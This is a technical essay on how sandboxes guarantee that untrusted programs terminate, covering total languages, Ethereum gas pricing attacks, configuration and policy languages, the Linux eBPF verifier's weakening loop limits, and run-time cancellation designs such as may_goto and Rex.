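A total language is one in which every program stops on every input. If such a language can add one, it can't express its own evaluation function u, which takes the code of a program and an input x and returns the program's result on x. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose the language could express u. Then it would also contain the program p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. Let c be the code of p. By the definition of p, running p on c returns u(c, c) + 1. But u(c, c) is the result of running p on c, so this result would have to be one more than itself. That is a contradiction because every program in a total language returns a result. In a universal language there is no contradiction, because p can run forever on its own code.

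People therefore believed that no language of this kind could have a self-interpreter. Then Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, built one for F-omega, a language with an elaborate type system in which every program stops. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem because their interpreter takes a different kind of input. In the proof above, every program's code is a number, so u can take the same number both as a program and as that program's input. In F-omega, the type of a program's representation depends on the type of the program, so the type checker need not accept an expression that uses one representation in both roles, as the proof requires.

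How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, shows that almost any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under Brown and Palsberg's definition. He represents each program as a pair containing its code number and the simplified program itself, so the "interpreter" just takes the program out of the pair. Bauer admits that this abuses the definition and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a much better structure, but he concludes that the field needs a better definition. Ding and Zhang consider an interpreter closer to the ones programmers use, which takes any program as text, checks its types, and returns either a result or an error message. They show that the old argument also applies to such an interpreter if it comes with a way to combine the text of a program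 with the text of its input, so F-omega can't express one that does.

The loss seems small for a sandbox. Turner notes that a stronger total language can contain the interpreter for a weaker one, and that the theorem does not prevent a total language from containing its own compiler. A total language can also contain an interpreter that takes a step limit as an argument and stops when it reaches that limit.

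Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that programs in a restricted language also sometimes have to be far longer than their unrestricted equivalents. For any computable function h, however fast it grows, and every large enough n, there is a number that an ordinary program of at most n characters can output but no LOOP program of h(n) characters or fewer can. The ordinary program lists all the LOOP programs of up to h(n) characters, runs each with its registers at zero, and outputs one more than the largest result, a number that none of them outputs. It always finishes because LOOP programs always stop. It contains only a LOOP interpreter, a program for h and the few digits of n, so it fits within n characters when n is large enough. A longer LOOP program can output the same number by repeating X = X + 1 as many times as necessary.

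If h(n) is 2^n and the ordinary program fits into 1,000 characters, the shortest LOOP program for the same number has more than 2^1,000 characters and would not fit into the observable universe. The same argument applies to any total language that an ordinary program can interpret. But no one needs a configuration file to contain a number chosen to be larger than everything on a list, and Turner's examples suggest that the restriction usually causes no more than some inconvenience.

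### The billion laughs file

XML, a common text format for documents and data, lets a file define abbreviations, called entities, at the top and use them later. An entity can refer to other entities but not to itself, directly or indirectly, so replacing entities with their definitions always ends. The "billion laughs" file follows this rule but expands to a billion copies of "lol". It defines one entity as "lol", a second as ten copies of the first, a third as ten copies of the second, and so on for nine such tenfold steps. The body of the file uses the last entity once.

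The "billion laughs" XML file is less than a kilobyte long, but it expands to 10^9 copies of "lol", or three gigabytes of text. Each further level of nested entities adds one short line to the file and multiplies the memory needed to expand it by ten. A certificate that entity expansion always stops would be correct, but it would not keep a server from running out of memory. Parsers can resist the attack by limiting the amount of expansion, either in total or relative to the size of the file.

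Some security researchers see such problems as evidence that designers should choose simpler input formats. Their approach, language-theoretic security, owes much to Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson. It treats the set of valid inputs as a formal language and the parser as a machine that recognises it. The simplest languages in the usual classification are regular, which means that a finite automaton can recognise them, as it can dates written as eight digits. Context-free languages also allow nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, and a machine needs a stack to track the depth. Proponents advise protocol designers to use only regular or context-free formats, for which software can generate the parser automatically from a description of the format.

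The case is strongest for regular languages and for deterministic context-free languages, in which the parser never has to guess between two readings. A parser for either can finish in time proportional to the input's length. An algorithm can also determine whether two of these parsers accept the same inputs, which is useful when a firewall and the server behind it must interpret a message the same way. No algorithm can make this comparison for context-free languages in general. The general-purpose recognition method that Meyer and Ritchie mention takes time proportional to the cube of the input's length, or about 10^18 steps for a one-megabyte file. The advice would therefore be better if it stopped at deterministic languages.

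A simple input format does not limit what a program does with the input after accepting it. A calculator's grammar can be deterministic and context-free and still accept 9^(9^9), whose value has about 370 million digits. Advocates of simple input formats also argue that if the set of valid inputs is undecidable, no partial method of separating safe inputs from unsafe ones is likely to be good enough. This is a fair warning about filters that look for known attacks, but it is too pessimistic about sound checkers, which can reject any input they can't classify.

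### Counting steps while the program runs

Metering lets programmers keep using an ordinary universal language. The host gives each program a budget, deducts from it for every instruction, and stops the program when the budget runs out. If every pass around a loop uses at least one unit, a program with a budget of a million units can't make more than a million passes. This proof holds for any program, so the host doesn't need to examine the program beforehand.

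Ethereum, a blockchain on which users can run programs called smart contracts, is the best-known example. Thousands of computers repeat each contract's calculations to check the result, so an endless loop would block all of them. Perez and Livshits (2020), in *Broken Metre*, explain how Ethereum charges for computation in units of gas. As of early 2020, a program that multiplied 2 by 3 and stored the answer in an empty location cost 20,014 gas:

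- three instructions that supply numbers, at 3 gas each
- one multiplication, at 5 gas
- one write to storage, at 20,000 gas

Every transaction also used a flat 21,000 gas, which brought the total to 41,014. The sender offers a price per unit of gas and pays for the gas the program uses, even if the program fails. The transactions in a block could together use at most 10 million gas.

WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that runs in browsers and on servers, has no built-in meter, but a host can add one. Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly outside browsers, measures execution in units called fuel and deducts one unit for most instructions. It compiles the program with extra instructions that count fuel, so the limit holds only if the compiler is correct. Wasmtime also has a faster method, in which the program checks a shared counter at the start of each function and each pass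 of a loop, and stops if the host has advanced the counter past a deadline. If the host advances the counter by the clock, the program can stop at different points in different runs. Ethereum couldn't use this method because its computers have to agree on whether each program finished.

A metered program can stop without finishing its task. On Ethereum, this can lock up money permanently. Perez and Livshits describe MadMax, a tool that looks for contracts that loop over every user. Once such a contract has enough users, it runs out of gas every time, and nobody can withdraw the funds. Another tool, Gastap, calculates sound upper bounds on a contract's gas use before it runs. If the gas supplied is above that bound, the program will finish. Gastap found a bound for almost all the real contracts its developers tried, although no tool could succeed on every contract because the language is universal.

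### When the prices are wrong

Metering guarantees a limit in units, but an operator needs a limit in seconds and bytes. The conversion depends on how many units each instruction counts for, and two attacks in 2016 exploited instructions that counted for too few units for the resources they used.

In September 2016, attackers filled Ethereum transactions with EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another contract's code. Each use cost 20 gas, so an attacker could execute about 1,500 for less than a cent, but each could require a disk search. When Perez and Livshits replayed the malicious transactions, each took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. During the attack, Ethereum produced blocks at less than half its normal rate.

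Shortly afterwards, attackers used SUICIDE, an instruction that deletes a contract and sends its money to an address the contract specifies. The instruction was free, and Ethereum created the address if it didn't exist, so attackers could add new entries at almost no cost. They soon overloaded the memory of the computers running the network. The EIP-150 update raised the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700 gas and the price of SUICIDE from 0 to 5,000, with an extra charge for creating an address.

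These corrections fixed individual prices. To find out whether others were wrong, Perez and Livshits replayed two and a half months of transactions from 2018 and timed the instructions. Even for simple arithmetic, the prices didn't match the running times. Multiplication and division both cost 5 gas, but a division took almost five times as long. Raising a number to a power cost about ten times as much as a division but was 40% faster.

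The bigger problem was instructions that might have to read from a disk. Large test contracts ran between 24 and 33 times faster when their data was already in memory, but Ethereum charged the same price in both cases. Basing the price on the slowest case would keep the time limit sound, but would greatly overcharge users whose data was in memory. The slowest case also gets slower over time, because the records Ethereum has to search keep growing.

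Perez and Livshits then used a genetic algorithm to look for the slowest programs per unit of gas. It started with random programs that favoured slow instructions, combined parts of the slowest ones, made random changes, and repeated. An average transaction on their machine used about 20 million gas per second. After 243 generations, the algorithm had found programs that used only 107,000 gas per second, about 190 times slower. Ethereum's designers originally aimed for a million gas per second, so these programs were about nine times slower than that target.

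They tested these programs on the main versions of the software that runs Ethereum:

| Software | Time to run 10 million gas of malicious code |
|---|---|
| Aleth | 93.6 seconds |
| Geth | 75.6 seconds |
| Parity | 47.1 seconds |
| Parity on a faster computer | 18.2 seconds |
| Geth after a fix | 3.3 seconds |

A new block appeared about every 13 seconds, so a computer that took longer than that over each block would keep falling further behind. An attacker could delay Geth, the most widely used version, by 13 seconds without filling the whole block, for about $0.74 per block at the time. Perez and Livshits couldn't say how many computers would have fallen behind, because there was little information about the hardware people used. The Ethereum developers replied to the report the next day and paid a reward of $5,000. The fix that brought Geth down to 3.3 seconds made the disk searches faster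 without changing the prices.

Their claim that processor time seems completely uncorrelated with gas is too strong. Their own correlation coefficient for the two after EIP-150 is about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The coefficient for storage and gas is about 0.9. Gas was therefore a poor but still meaningful measure of time. It would be good enough for billing ordinary users, but not for defending against an attacker, who can search for the programs with the largest errors.

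Setting better prices is difficult because, as *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) points out, the code that carries out an instruction can take several paths that use different resources, and anyone who wants to measure it has to find and test them all. As Perez and Livshits describe it, the proposal charges extra when a contract uses one instruction far more often than contracts have in the past. They doubt that this would stop an attacker who knew about it. The programs their genetic algorithm produces mix several slow instructions, so they would probably be harder to catch this way.

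Even accurate gas prices go out of date as the mix of work changes. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 on Ethereum and on Base, a separate network that runs the same kind of program. Writing to storage accounted for 34.9% of the gas that programs used on Ethereum, while reading from storage (29.2%) and computation (24.3%) took large shares on Base. Ethereum doubled its gas limit that year, and its mix shifted towards computation. Heimbach and Babel conclude that a single unit with fixed relative prices doesn't suit such varied work, and argue for metering different resources separately.

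*SoK: Security Analysis of Blockchain-based Cryptocurrency* (2025) reports that attacks of this kind have gradually faded from attention since Ethereum introduced gas. That seems odd, because both 2016 attacks happened on a network that already had gas. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) more usefully recommends treating prices as measurements that need regular correction.

### Configuration languages, policy languages and interpreters for AI agents

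Several widely used languages restrict their syntax and leave metering to the host. Starlark, a simplified form of Python used by the build tool Bazel, normally has no recursion or while loops. Its for loops go through a finite sequence that the program can't change during the loop, so they work much like the loops in LOOP. The six-line program that computes 2^N translates directly into Starlark, so the Go version lets the host set a maximum number of steps.

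CEL, which Google developed for short conditions such as whether a request satisfies a rule, is more restricted. A CEL program is a single expression, and its only loops test or transform each element of a list. Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many computers, lets users attach CEL rules to the data it stores. Kubernetes estimates the most computation a rule could require before accepting it, much as the Linux kernel checks a BPF program before loading it, and also meters the rule's computation when it runs. The estimate depends on the maximum length of each list, so Kubernetes may reject a harmless rule because its author didn't declare a maximum length.

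Cedar, Amazon's language for deciding who may do what, has no loops and no way to define functions. A policy can only compare and combine facts about a request. These limits make policies fast to evaluate and their meaning easier to analyse. A tool can translate two versions of a policy into logical formulas and determine whether any request would get different answers from the two. For programs in a universal language, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for such comparisons.

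Interpreters for AI agents tend to rely on metering instead, because the language models that write the programs tend to produce ordinary Python. The interpreter in Hugging Face's smolagents library keeps while loops, counts operations and stops the program at a limit. It also allows only imports the host has listed. Counting operations has the same weakness as gas. In Python, 9 ** 9 ** 9 contains only two operations but can take a very long time to compute, so limiting run time also requires a clock. A step limit also doesn't restrict the agent's authority, since sending an email through a tool is a single operation.

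## The Linux eBPF verifier: what it guarantees and what later features changed

Some hosts rely on a checker instead of a total language or a meter. The Linux kernel has used one, the eBPF verifier, since 2014. Every program that the first version accepted was certain to finish after at most 4,096 of its own instructions. Recent versions accept programs that could run for 19 hours without a break or keep restarting themselves forever. The developers had a reasonable argument that each new feature would terminate, but those arguments did not cover the features in combination.

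eBPF lets a user attach a small program to an event in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The event might be the arrival of a network packet, and the kernel then runs the program every time a packet arrives. (The name comes from "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", and developers often shorten it to BPF.) The first programs filtered packets. People now also use eBPF to monitor systems, enforce security rules, speed up storage and schedule processors. Cilium's *BPF Architecture* explains that eBPF consists of more than an instruction set. It also includes maps, which store data under keys, helper functions, through which a program calls on the kernel, and tail calls, which jump from one program to another.

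The kernel translates each program into the processor's own instructions and runs it with the kernel's privileges. According to *Verifier*, a page on the developer documentation site eBPF Docs, this makes programs fast because they need no slow checks while they run. A bad program could therefore also corrupt memory, leak secrets or hang the machine, so the verifier has to catch such programs before they run.

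### How the verifier examines a program

The verifier works through a program's instructions in order, but with ranges of possible values instead of actual ones. Suppose register R3 could hold anything from 10 to 30 when the program reaches the instruction "if R3 > 20". The verifier follows one branch with R3 between 21 and 30, and queues the other, with R3 between 10 and 20, for later.

The verifier uses these ranges to check memory accesses. Suppose a program reads byte number R3 of a 64-byte record, with bytes numbered from 0. If R3 could be anything from 0 to 255, the verifier rejects the program. If an earlier branch has diverted every value above 63, the range is 0 to 63 and the read is safe. The verifier also tracks which registers hold pointers (memory addresses) and whether a pointer might be null, as it is when a map lookup fails. The program must test for null before it uses such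 a pointer.

Thirty branches in a row can produce 2^30 paths, or about a billion. The verifier avoids following them all by pruning, which means it stops exploring a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, fully checked state covers. It also rejects any program that would require it to explore too many instructions, so it is incomplete by design.

*Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties the verifier tries to establish. A program must stay within the memory it may use, treat data as the right type, release every lock and other resource it acquires, terminate, and not overflow its stack (the memory for its local variables). The memory rules limit the program's authority, as does the kernel's list of allowed helper functions for each program type.

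### From 4,096 instructions to a million

The original verifier ensured termination by banning loops. A program with no backward jumps can execute each instruction at most once, so the 4,096-instruction limit on program length also limited running time. At a billion instructions a second, the longest allowed program's own code would take about four microseconds. Programmers who needed a loop had the compiler copy the loop body once for each pass, which worked only if they knew the number of passes in advance and the expanded program stayed within the limit.

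The developers' original plan for loops would have kept this guarantee. The kernel's documentation described a search for loops with which a program "terminates in less than 4096 instructions", until Starovoitov (2019), in *Document the verifier limits*, removed those words. The sentence now mentions only "bounded loops". (The current Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* still answers the question of whether loops can be supported safely with "It's not clear yet", years after the kernel began to support them.)

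This table shows how the limits changed. Most of the version numbers come from eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* and its companion pages.

| Kernel version | Feature | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.18 (2014) | Programs without loops | 4,096 instructions |
| 4.2 | Tail calls | 33 calls in a chain |
| 5.2 | Larger programs | 1 million instructions explored by the verifier |
| 5.3 | Bounded loops | Every pass counts towards the million |
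| 5.13 | A helper that runs a function on each element of a map | The number of elements |
| 5.15 | Timers | None on the number of restarts |
| 5.17 | `bpf_loop` | 2^23 passes per call |
| 6.4 | Numeric iterators | 2^23 passes per loop |
| Patch of March 2024 | `may_goto` | About 8 million passes per stack frame |
| Patch of March 2025 | Timed `may_goto` | About a quarter of a second per stack frame, for an empty loop |

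Isovalent, a company that develops eBPF tools, instead dates the million-instruction limit and bounded loops to version 5.4 and `bpf_loop` to 6.1, possibly because these long-term support releases were the first versions with those features that many of its customers would have run. Sources also disagree on the maximum number of tail calls. Isovalent gives 31, while one page of eBPF Docs gives 32 and another 33. The actual limit was already 33 when a kernel patch, *Change value of MAX_TAIL_CALL_CNT from 32 to 33*, changed the constant in the code to match. The million-instruction limit applies only to privileged users, and the kernel still limits unprivileged users' programs to 4,096 instructions.

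The verifier checks a bounded loop by simulating every pass. A loop that runs 100 times, with 20 instructions and a few branches in its body, uses a few thousand instructions of the million-instruction limit. A loop over the contents of a network packet can reach the limit because the packet's length is a 16-bit number, which could be as high as 65,535. Programmers usually fix this by adding a line that caps the loop at a fixed number of bytes, such as the first 100.

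Bounded loops let programs run longer but still left a useful limit on their running time. The verifier had to explore every pass through a loop, so a program could not execute more of its own instructions than the verifier had explored. The verifier could explore at most a million instructions, which take about a millisecond to run at a billion per second.

Tail calls loosened this limit. eBPF Docs' *Tail calls* explains that the verifier checks each program in a chain separately, with its own allowance, and that programmers often split their code for this reason. The first program and 33 successors can together execute up to 34 million instructions, which still takes only about 34 milliseconds.

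### Loops that the verifier does not simulate

Simulating every pass was slow, and the verifier rejected many harmless loops because it reached its instruction limit before the loop ended. *A different approach to BPF loops* (Corbet, November 2021) describes a proposal by Joanne Koong for a helper function called `bpf_loop`. The program passes it a number of iterations and a callback, a function that the helper calls once per iteration. The kernel counts the iterations, and the callback can end the loop early but can't extend it. One test program that had taken nearly 30 seconds to verify took 0.15 seconds with the new helper.

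`bpf_loop` is close to the LOOP instruction in Meyer and Ritchie's language, and it is certain to stop for the same reason, if the callback stops. Unlike LOOP, it allows at most 2^23 (8,388,608) passes.

Iterators, which arrived later, let programmers write similar loops without a separate callback. Each pass starts by requesting the next element, and the iterator eventually returns null when none is left. According to eBPF Docs, the verifier considers both cases. It first assumes null and checks that the program can reach its end. It then assumes another element and follows the loop body until the next request. If the program arrives there in a state equivalent to one already examined, the verifier has found a closed set of states, like those in the busy beaver proof, and further passes can't lead outside it.

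Here a closed set proves that the loop body is safe, whereas for the busy beaver machines it proved that a machine would never halt. The loop ends because the iterator is guaranteed to return null eventually. Proving safety and termination this way doesn't require knowing the number of passes. Nakryiko, who wrote the numeric iterator, notes that its start and end points are unknown during verification, although the iterator enforces the same maximum as `bpf_loop`.

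These loops broke the connection between the verifier's work and the program's. The limit of a million instructions still controls how long verification takes, but the verifier now explores a loop body a few times and the program may execute it eight million times. (The helper for map elements had already weakened the connection, since a map can have a great many elements.)

### Nested loops

A `bpf_loop` callback can itself call `bpf_loop`. When Corbet described the proposal, he expected that this would cause no trouble. It would be easy to calculate the greatest number of instructions a loop could execute, he wrote, and that calculation, together with the limit on stack depth, would prevent nested loops from running almost for ever. The arithmetic turned out differently:

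| Levels of loops | Passes through the innermost body | Time at one nanosecond each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^23, about 8.4 million | 8.4 milliseconds |
| 2 | 2^46, about 70 trillion | 19.5 hours |
| 3 | 2^69, about 5.9 × 10^20 | 18,700 years |

One nanosecond is a realistic figure for a very small loop body, but a body that does something useful takes longer. Dwivedi (2025) timed empty loops on an Intel server and measured 1.19 nanoseconds per pass for a numeric iterator.

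The kernel restricts nesting, but not enough to prevent very long running times. Its documentation mentions a limit on nested function calls and a 512-byte stack. The source code sets the call limit at eight functions, including the main program, and each `bpf_loop` callback counts as one, which leaves room for seven levels of loops. A callback that only increments a number needs very little stack, so three levels fit easily. Numeric iterators have no callbacks, so nested iterator loops don't count towards the call limit. These limits restrict memory use, but a program can run for thousands of years with very little memory. To limit running time, the verifier would have to multiply the nested loops' iteration counts together and reject the program if the product were too large, which it doesn't do.

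Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, tried this on a real kernel with a program that nested calls to `bpf_loop` and read and wrote random elements of a map in the innermost body. The verifier accepted the program. They could make it run as long as they wished, and they let it run for 800 seconds.

All that time, the program held a read lock for RCU (read-copy-update), which the kernel uses to share frequently read data. When the kernel replaces such data, it waits for all readers of the old version to finish before reusing the memory. A reader that runs for 800 seconds delays that reuse, and the experiment triggered Linux's warnings about stalled readers.

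Jia, Sahu and colleagues calculated that more nesting, combined with tail calls, would let a program run for millions of years. This is plausible, since three levels of loops in each of 34 chained programs would take about 640,000 years at one nanosecond per pass, and more than a million years at two nanoseconds.

### Helper functions as escape hatches

`bpf_loop` is one of many helper functions, and Jia, Sahu and colleagues argue that helpers in general undo the verifier's guarantees. The verifier checks the arguments a program passes to a helper, but not the helper's own code, which is ordinary kernel code in C. They call helpers "escape hatches" because developers add them to let programs do things the verifier could not check or eBPF could not express.

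Version 5.18 of the kernel had 249 helpers, and the developers were adding about 50 every two years. Some are trivial, such as one that returns the current process's ID. But 52.2% call at least 30 other kernel functions, directly or indirectly, and one, `bpf_sys_bpf`, can reach 4,845. Jia, Sahu and colleagues found a bug in `bpf_sys_bpf`. The helper accepts a record that can contain a pointer, and the verifier does not check the record's contents. When they put a null pointer there, the helper tried to use it and the kernel crashed. The kernel's developers later determined that an attacker could use the bug to read any part of the kernel's memory.

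The crash is the more serious of the two failures. The long-running program does eventually stop, so it is still true that every accepted program stops, even though this no longer protects anybody. But the claim that a program can only access permitted memory was false once the helper was included. A certificate for eBPF has to cover the helpers as well as the program and the verifier, and nothing has been proved about most of that code.

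How much these weaknesses matter depends on who can load programs. Jia, Qin and colleagues report that eBPF no longer aims to serve unprivileged users, and they treat its safety rules as protection against programmers' mistakes. An administrator is unlikely to nest three loops of eight million passes each by accident. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes the verifier as a security boundary that must accept untrusted programs and determine whether they are safe. The weaknesses are much more serious in that role, because an attacker would choose the largest loop counts the kernel allowed.

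### A timer that restarts itself

Nested loops can take thousands of years to end, but timers, which came to eBPF slightly earlier than `bpf_loop`, let a program run forever. A program can use a timer to schedule a function for later, for example to delete expired records from a map. eBPF Docs' *eBPF timers* notes that the function can set its own timer again before it finishes, and so run "endlessly after just a single trigger event". This is deliberate, and one of the Linux kernel's own tests contains a timer function that schedules itself to run again about 35 seconds later.

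Isovalent used such a timer in 2024 to run Conway's Game of Life. A program attached to outgoing network traffic waits for a packet on a particular port and then starts a two-second timer. When the timer expires, a function calculates the next generation of cells, stores the grid in a map, and restarts the timer. A separate program outside the kernel displays the grid, because eBPF has no helper for drawing on a screen. The verifier can confirm that each calculation stops, but the timer keeps starting new ones until somebody ends the game.

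From this, Isovalent concludes that eBPF is Turing-complete, because the Game of Life is and any language that can implement it must be too. This does not follow, because the proof that Life is universal needs a grid without edges, and a map has a fixed maximum number of entries, which the programmer declares beforehand. Any game on a finite grid must eventually stop changing or enter a cycle. Universality requires both unlimited running time and unlimited memory, and Isovalent's program shows only that eBPF has unlimited running time.

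Isovalent's conclusion is right under the usual idealisation that memory grows as needed. A timer function could then carry out one step of a Turing machine each time it runs, with a map as the tape. As with `mov`, the idealisation would have to change a rule as well as add memory, because the kernel stores a map's maximum size as a 32-bit number. The universal system would be the combination of eBPF programs and the kernel's timers, much as RPM needed a schedule of updates.

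Isovalent wanted to answer people who doubted that eBPF could handle complicated network protocols or encrypted connections. Universality is weak evidence that it can, because a universal system may still be too slow. The company still uses a conventional program called Envoy for much of this work.

An endless series of timer calls is much less dangerous to the kernel than one very long loop, because each call returns and the kernel can do other work in between. Only users with a particular privilege can create timers, and deleting the map that contains a timer cancels it. But a timer can have a delay of zero, so the kernel runs the function again as soon as possible. A limit on each call therefore does not limit the program's total processor time.

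### How limits combine

These features affect total running time in different ways. A chain of tail calls adds the programs' running times, and the total stays small only because the kernel also limits the chain's length. Nested loops multiply running times, so two or three nested loops of eight million iterations each make the limit too large to be useful. A timer that restarts itself runs its function forever, so the total has no limit even if each call takes a microsecond.

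Memory safety is easier than running time to establish for code that runs repeatedly. The verifier checks that each piece of code, if it starts in a permitted state, never makes a forbidden access and leaves a permitted state for whatever runs next. If every piece passes this check, memory accesses stay safe however often the pieces run, even if a timer function is called a billion times. Running time accumulates across calls, so bounding it requires a proof about the number of calls as well as a proof about each call.

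One way to restore the guarantee is to set a single budget for the whole run. Ethereum does this with gas. When one contract calls another, both draw on the gas that the sender supplied, so an attacker can't get more computation by nesting calls. Another way is to calculate the most work a program could do before it runs, as Kubernetes does for CEL rules. This would be very restrictive for eBPF, because the number of passes a loop needs is often unknown until the program runs. The verifier would have to assume the maximum for every such loop, and would then reject nearly every program with two nested loops, including one that goes through ten rows of ten cells.

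A stricter verifier would also conflict with the promise in the kernel documentation that future versions will accept every program that earlier versions accepted. If the developers keep this promise, they can allow new kinds of loops but can't ban old ones, so the guarantee about running time tends to get weaker with each version. Any new limit would probably have to apply while programs run.

### Stopping programs while they run

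Some readers of Corbet's article had already asked why the kernel didn't just count instructions. Others objected that counting would slow down programs that are meant to be fast. One commenter pointed out that the kernel would still need the verifier to check memory accesses, and that the verifier would have to become more complicated because it could no longer work out a variable's range by simulating each pass of a loop.

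The kernel has since adopted a form of counting. Starovoitov (2024), in *Introduce may_goto instruction*, added an instruction that does nothing on most passes through a loop. It also decrements a hidden counter, and when that runs out it makes the program leave the loop. Programmers writing in C place it in an ordinary loop with a macro called `cond_break`. The verifier can treat the loop much like one with an iterator, because it knows that the counter will run out. (It is still possible to get this wrong: Starovoitov later fixed a bug that made the verifier stop exploring when it had found a real infinite loop.)

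`may_goto` adds little running time. In Dwivedi's measurements, an empty loop using it took 0.36 nanoseconds per pass, less than a third of the time for the numeric iterator. The objection that any counter would ruin eBPF's performance therefore looks wrong for counters that run once per pass. But a test of empty loops on one server can't establish this for real programs.

The first version of `may_goto` allowed about eight million passes, which was too few for some uses, such as waiting for a lock. In March 2025 Dwivedi proposed replacing the fixed count with a time limit of a quarter of a second. Reading the clock on every pass would be slow, so the program reads it once every 65,535 passes. The feature was at first available only on x86 processors. Srinivasan (2026) has since accepted a version for powerpc64, and Jiang (2026) has submitted one for RISC-V.

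Nested loops can also run far longer than this limit. According to Starovoitov's *Merge branch 'timed-may_goto'*, the kernel tracks the limit separately for each stack frame, the part of the stack that belongs to one function call. If a loop calls a function whose own loop runs for the full quarter of a second each time, the outer loop reads the clock only after 65,535 calls, which take about four and a half hours. Dwivedi acknowledges that a loop with a complex body can exceed the quarter of a second, and leaves a limit on the program's total running time to a separate project on "cancellations".

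Cancelling a running program is difficult because it may hold a lock that the rest of the kernel needs. Williams and Sahu (2023), in *When BPF programs need to die*, proposed a way to stop one cleanly. The kernel would alter the program's helper calls so that they no longer acquired resources or did lengthy work, but would leave unchanged the calls that release resources. The program would then finish quickly. Because the verifier has already checked that every path through the program releases whatever it acquired, the kernel would not have to keep a list of resources to release. In this design, the verifier's guarantee that resources are released makes it safe to enforce termination while the program runs.

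The developers are considering similar changes to other rules. The verifier has traditionally prevented deadlocks, in which programs wait forever for each other's locks, by allowing a program to hold only one lock at a time. Alden (2024), in *Modernizing BPF for the next 10 years*, reports that Starovoitov wants to detect deadlocks at run time.

### Rex

Jia, Qin and colleagues built Rex, a system that does not use the verifier. Programmers write their kernel programs in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, so the compiler replaces much of the verifier's checking. A timer called a watchdog stops any program that runs too long, and Rex then releases the program's resources. Because the watchdog times the whole run, it also stops long-running nested loops that a limit on each loop would miss. Rex also checks at run time that the program does not overflow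 its stack.

The main argument for Rex is that the verifier is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some safe programs. Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made because the verifier rejected a safe program. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to break a program into smaller ones or otherwise simplify it. The BMC cache needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to split it into seven and connect them with tail calls. In another 22 cases, programmers had to get the compiler to produce code that the verifier would accept. Because the search targeted changes related to the verifier, it shows what kinds of false rejection occur but not how often.

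Strict limits on each program also encourage programmers to combine programs. BMC, for example, has seven parts that each pass the verifier separately, but the verifier never checks them together.

In Jia, Qin and colleagues' tests, Rex programs ran about as fast as eBPF ones. However, Rex users have to trust the Rust compiler and its tools, which are far larger than the eBPF verifier, as well as the code that stops a program and cleans up after it. Jia, Sahu and colleagues outlined the approach in a 2023 paper, in which a trusted compiler checks and signs each program. The kernel checks the signature and relies on the compiler to have checked the program.

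The design is still changing. In *Slaying the BPF Verifier*, Gattani (2026) writes that the first version's run-time protections had considerable performance and architectural drawbacks, a less favourable assessment than the original tests suggested. He presents a new version that does its checking at compile time, and he tries it with a process scheduler. The new version allows loops whose length is not known in advance, but the abstract does not explain what would stop one that ran too long.

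### Analysing loops without simulating them

Other developers want to keep the verifier and improve its reasoning. In *Moving BPF verifier towards classic data flow analysis techniques* (2025), Zingerman acknowledged that the verifier has trouble with loops. In *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (2026), he presented a possible solution based on scalar evolution, a method that compilers use.

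Suppose a loop starts with i = 0, adds 1 on each pass, and continues while i is less than 1,000. At present the verifier simulates all 1,000 passes. The new analysis first determines that i equals k after k passes, so i is always between 0 and 999 at the start of the loop body. The verifier then checks the body once for that whole range. After the addition, the range is 1 to 1,000, and on a second visit to the top of the loop the verifier finds no new values for the body. It therefore needs two visits instead of 1,000, and it also establishes that i is exactly 1,000 when the loop ends.

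If the same loop also changes a variable p in some complicated way, the verifier can't summarise p, so it still has to follow p pass by pass. But because it has replaced i with a range, it can't determine which pass is the last. It therefore checks an exit after every pass, each with a different value of p, which makes 1,000 exits where there should be one. Zingerman's current remedy is to count the remaining passes and permit an exit only when none is left. When one loop is inside another, the analysis of the outer loop treats every variable that the inner loop changes as unknown.

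Zingerman tested the analysis on 6,705 programs, 382 of which required the verifier to process more than 10,000 instructions. For 89 of those 382, the analysis reduced the verifier's work by more than half, and by up to 96%. But the verifier also rejected 38 programs that it had previously accepted. Five of them reached the million-instruction limit, and the other 33 failed early. That is a small proportion, but the developers have promised not to reject any program that used to pass, so Zingerman lists these failures as something to investigate.

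The analysis could also change what acceptance implies about running time. At present, all the passes of an ordinary `for` loop must still fit within the verifier's limit of a million instructions. With the new method, the verifier would need to visit a regular loop only twice, whether it makes 1,000 passes or a trillion. At one nanosecond per pass, a trillion passes would take about 17 minutes. The verifier could prevent this by rejecting loops above a maximum number of passes, since the analysis calculates that number anyway, and it could multiply the numbers for nested loops where it knows them. Zingerman's slides propose neither check and use the number only to make verification faster.

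## Tests and formal proofs of the checking software

A programming mistake in the eBPF verifier can make its certificates false. The trusted base of a certificate is everything that must work correctly for the certificate to be true. In Linux, it includes the verifier, the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code, the helper functions and the processor. Testing can find mistakes in these parts and mathematical proof can rule some of them out, but every proof has its own trusted base.

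### Wrong acceptances in the eBPF verifier

The verifier is a lot of code to trust. Huang, Sampson and colleagues report in *SoK: Challenges and Paths Toward Memory Safety for eBPF* that the verifier had more than 22,000 lines in Linux 6.11, 11 times as many as in its first version. Support for iterator loops alone added 595 lines in 2023.

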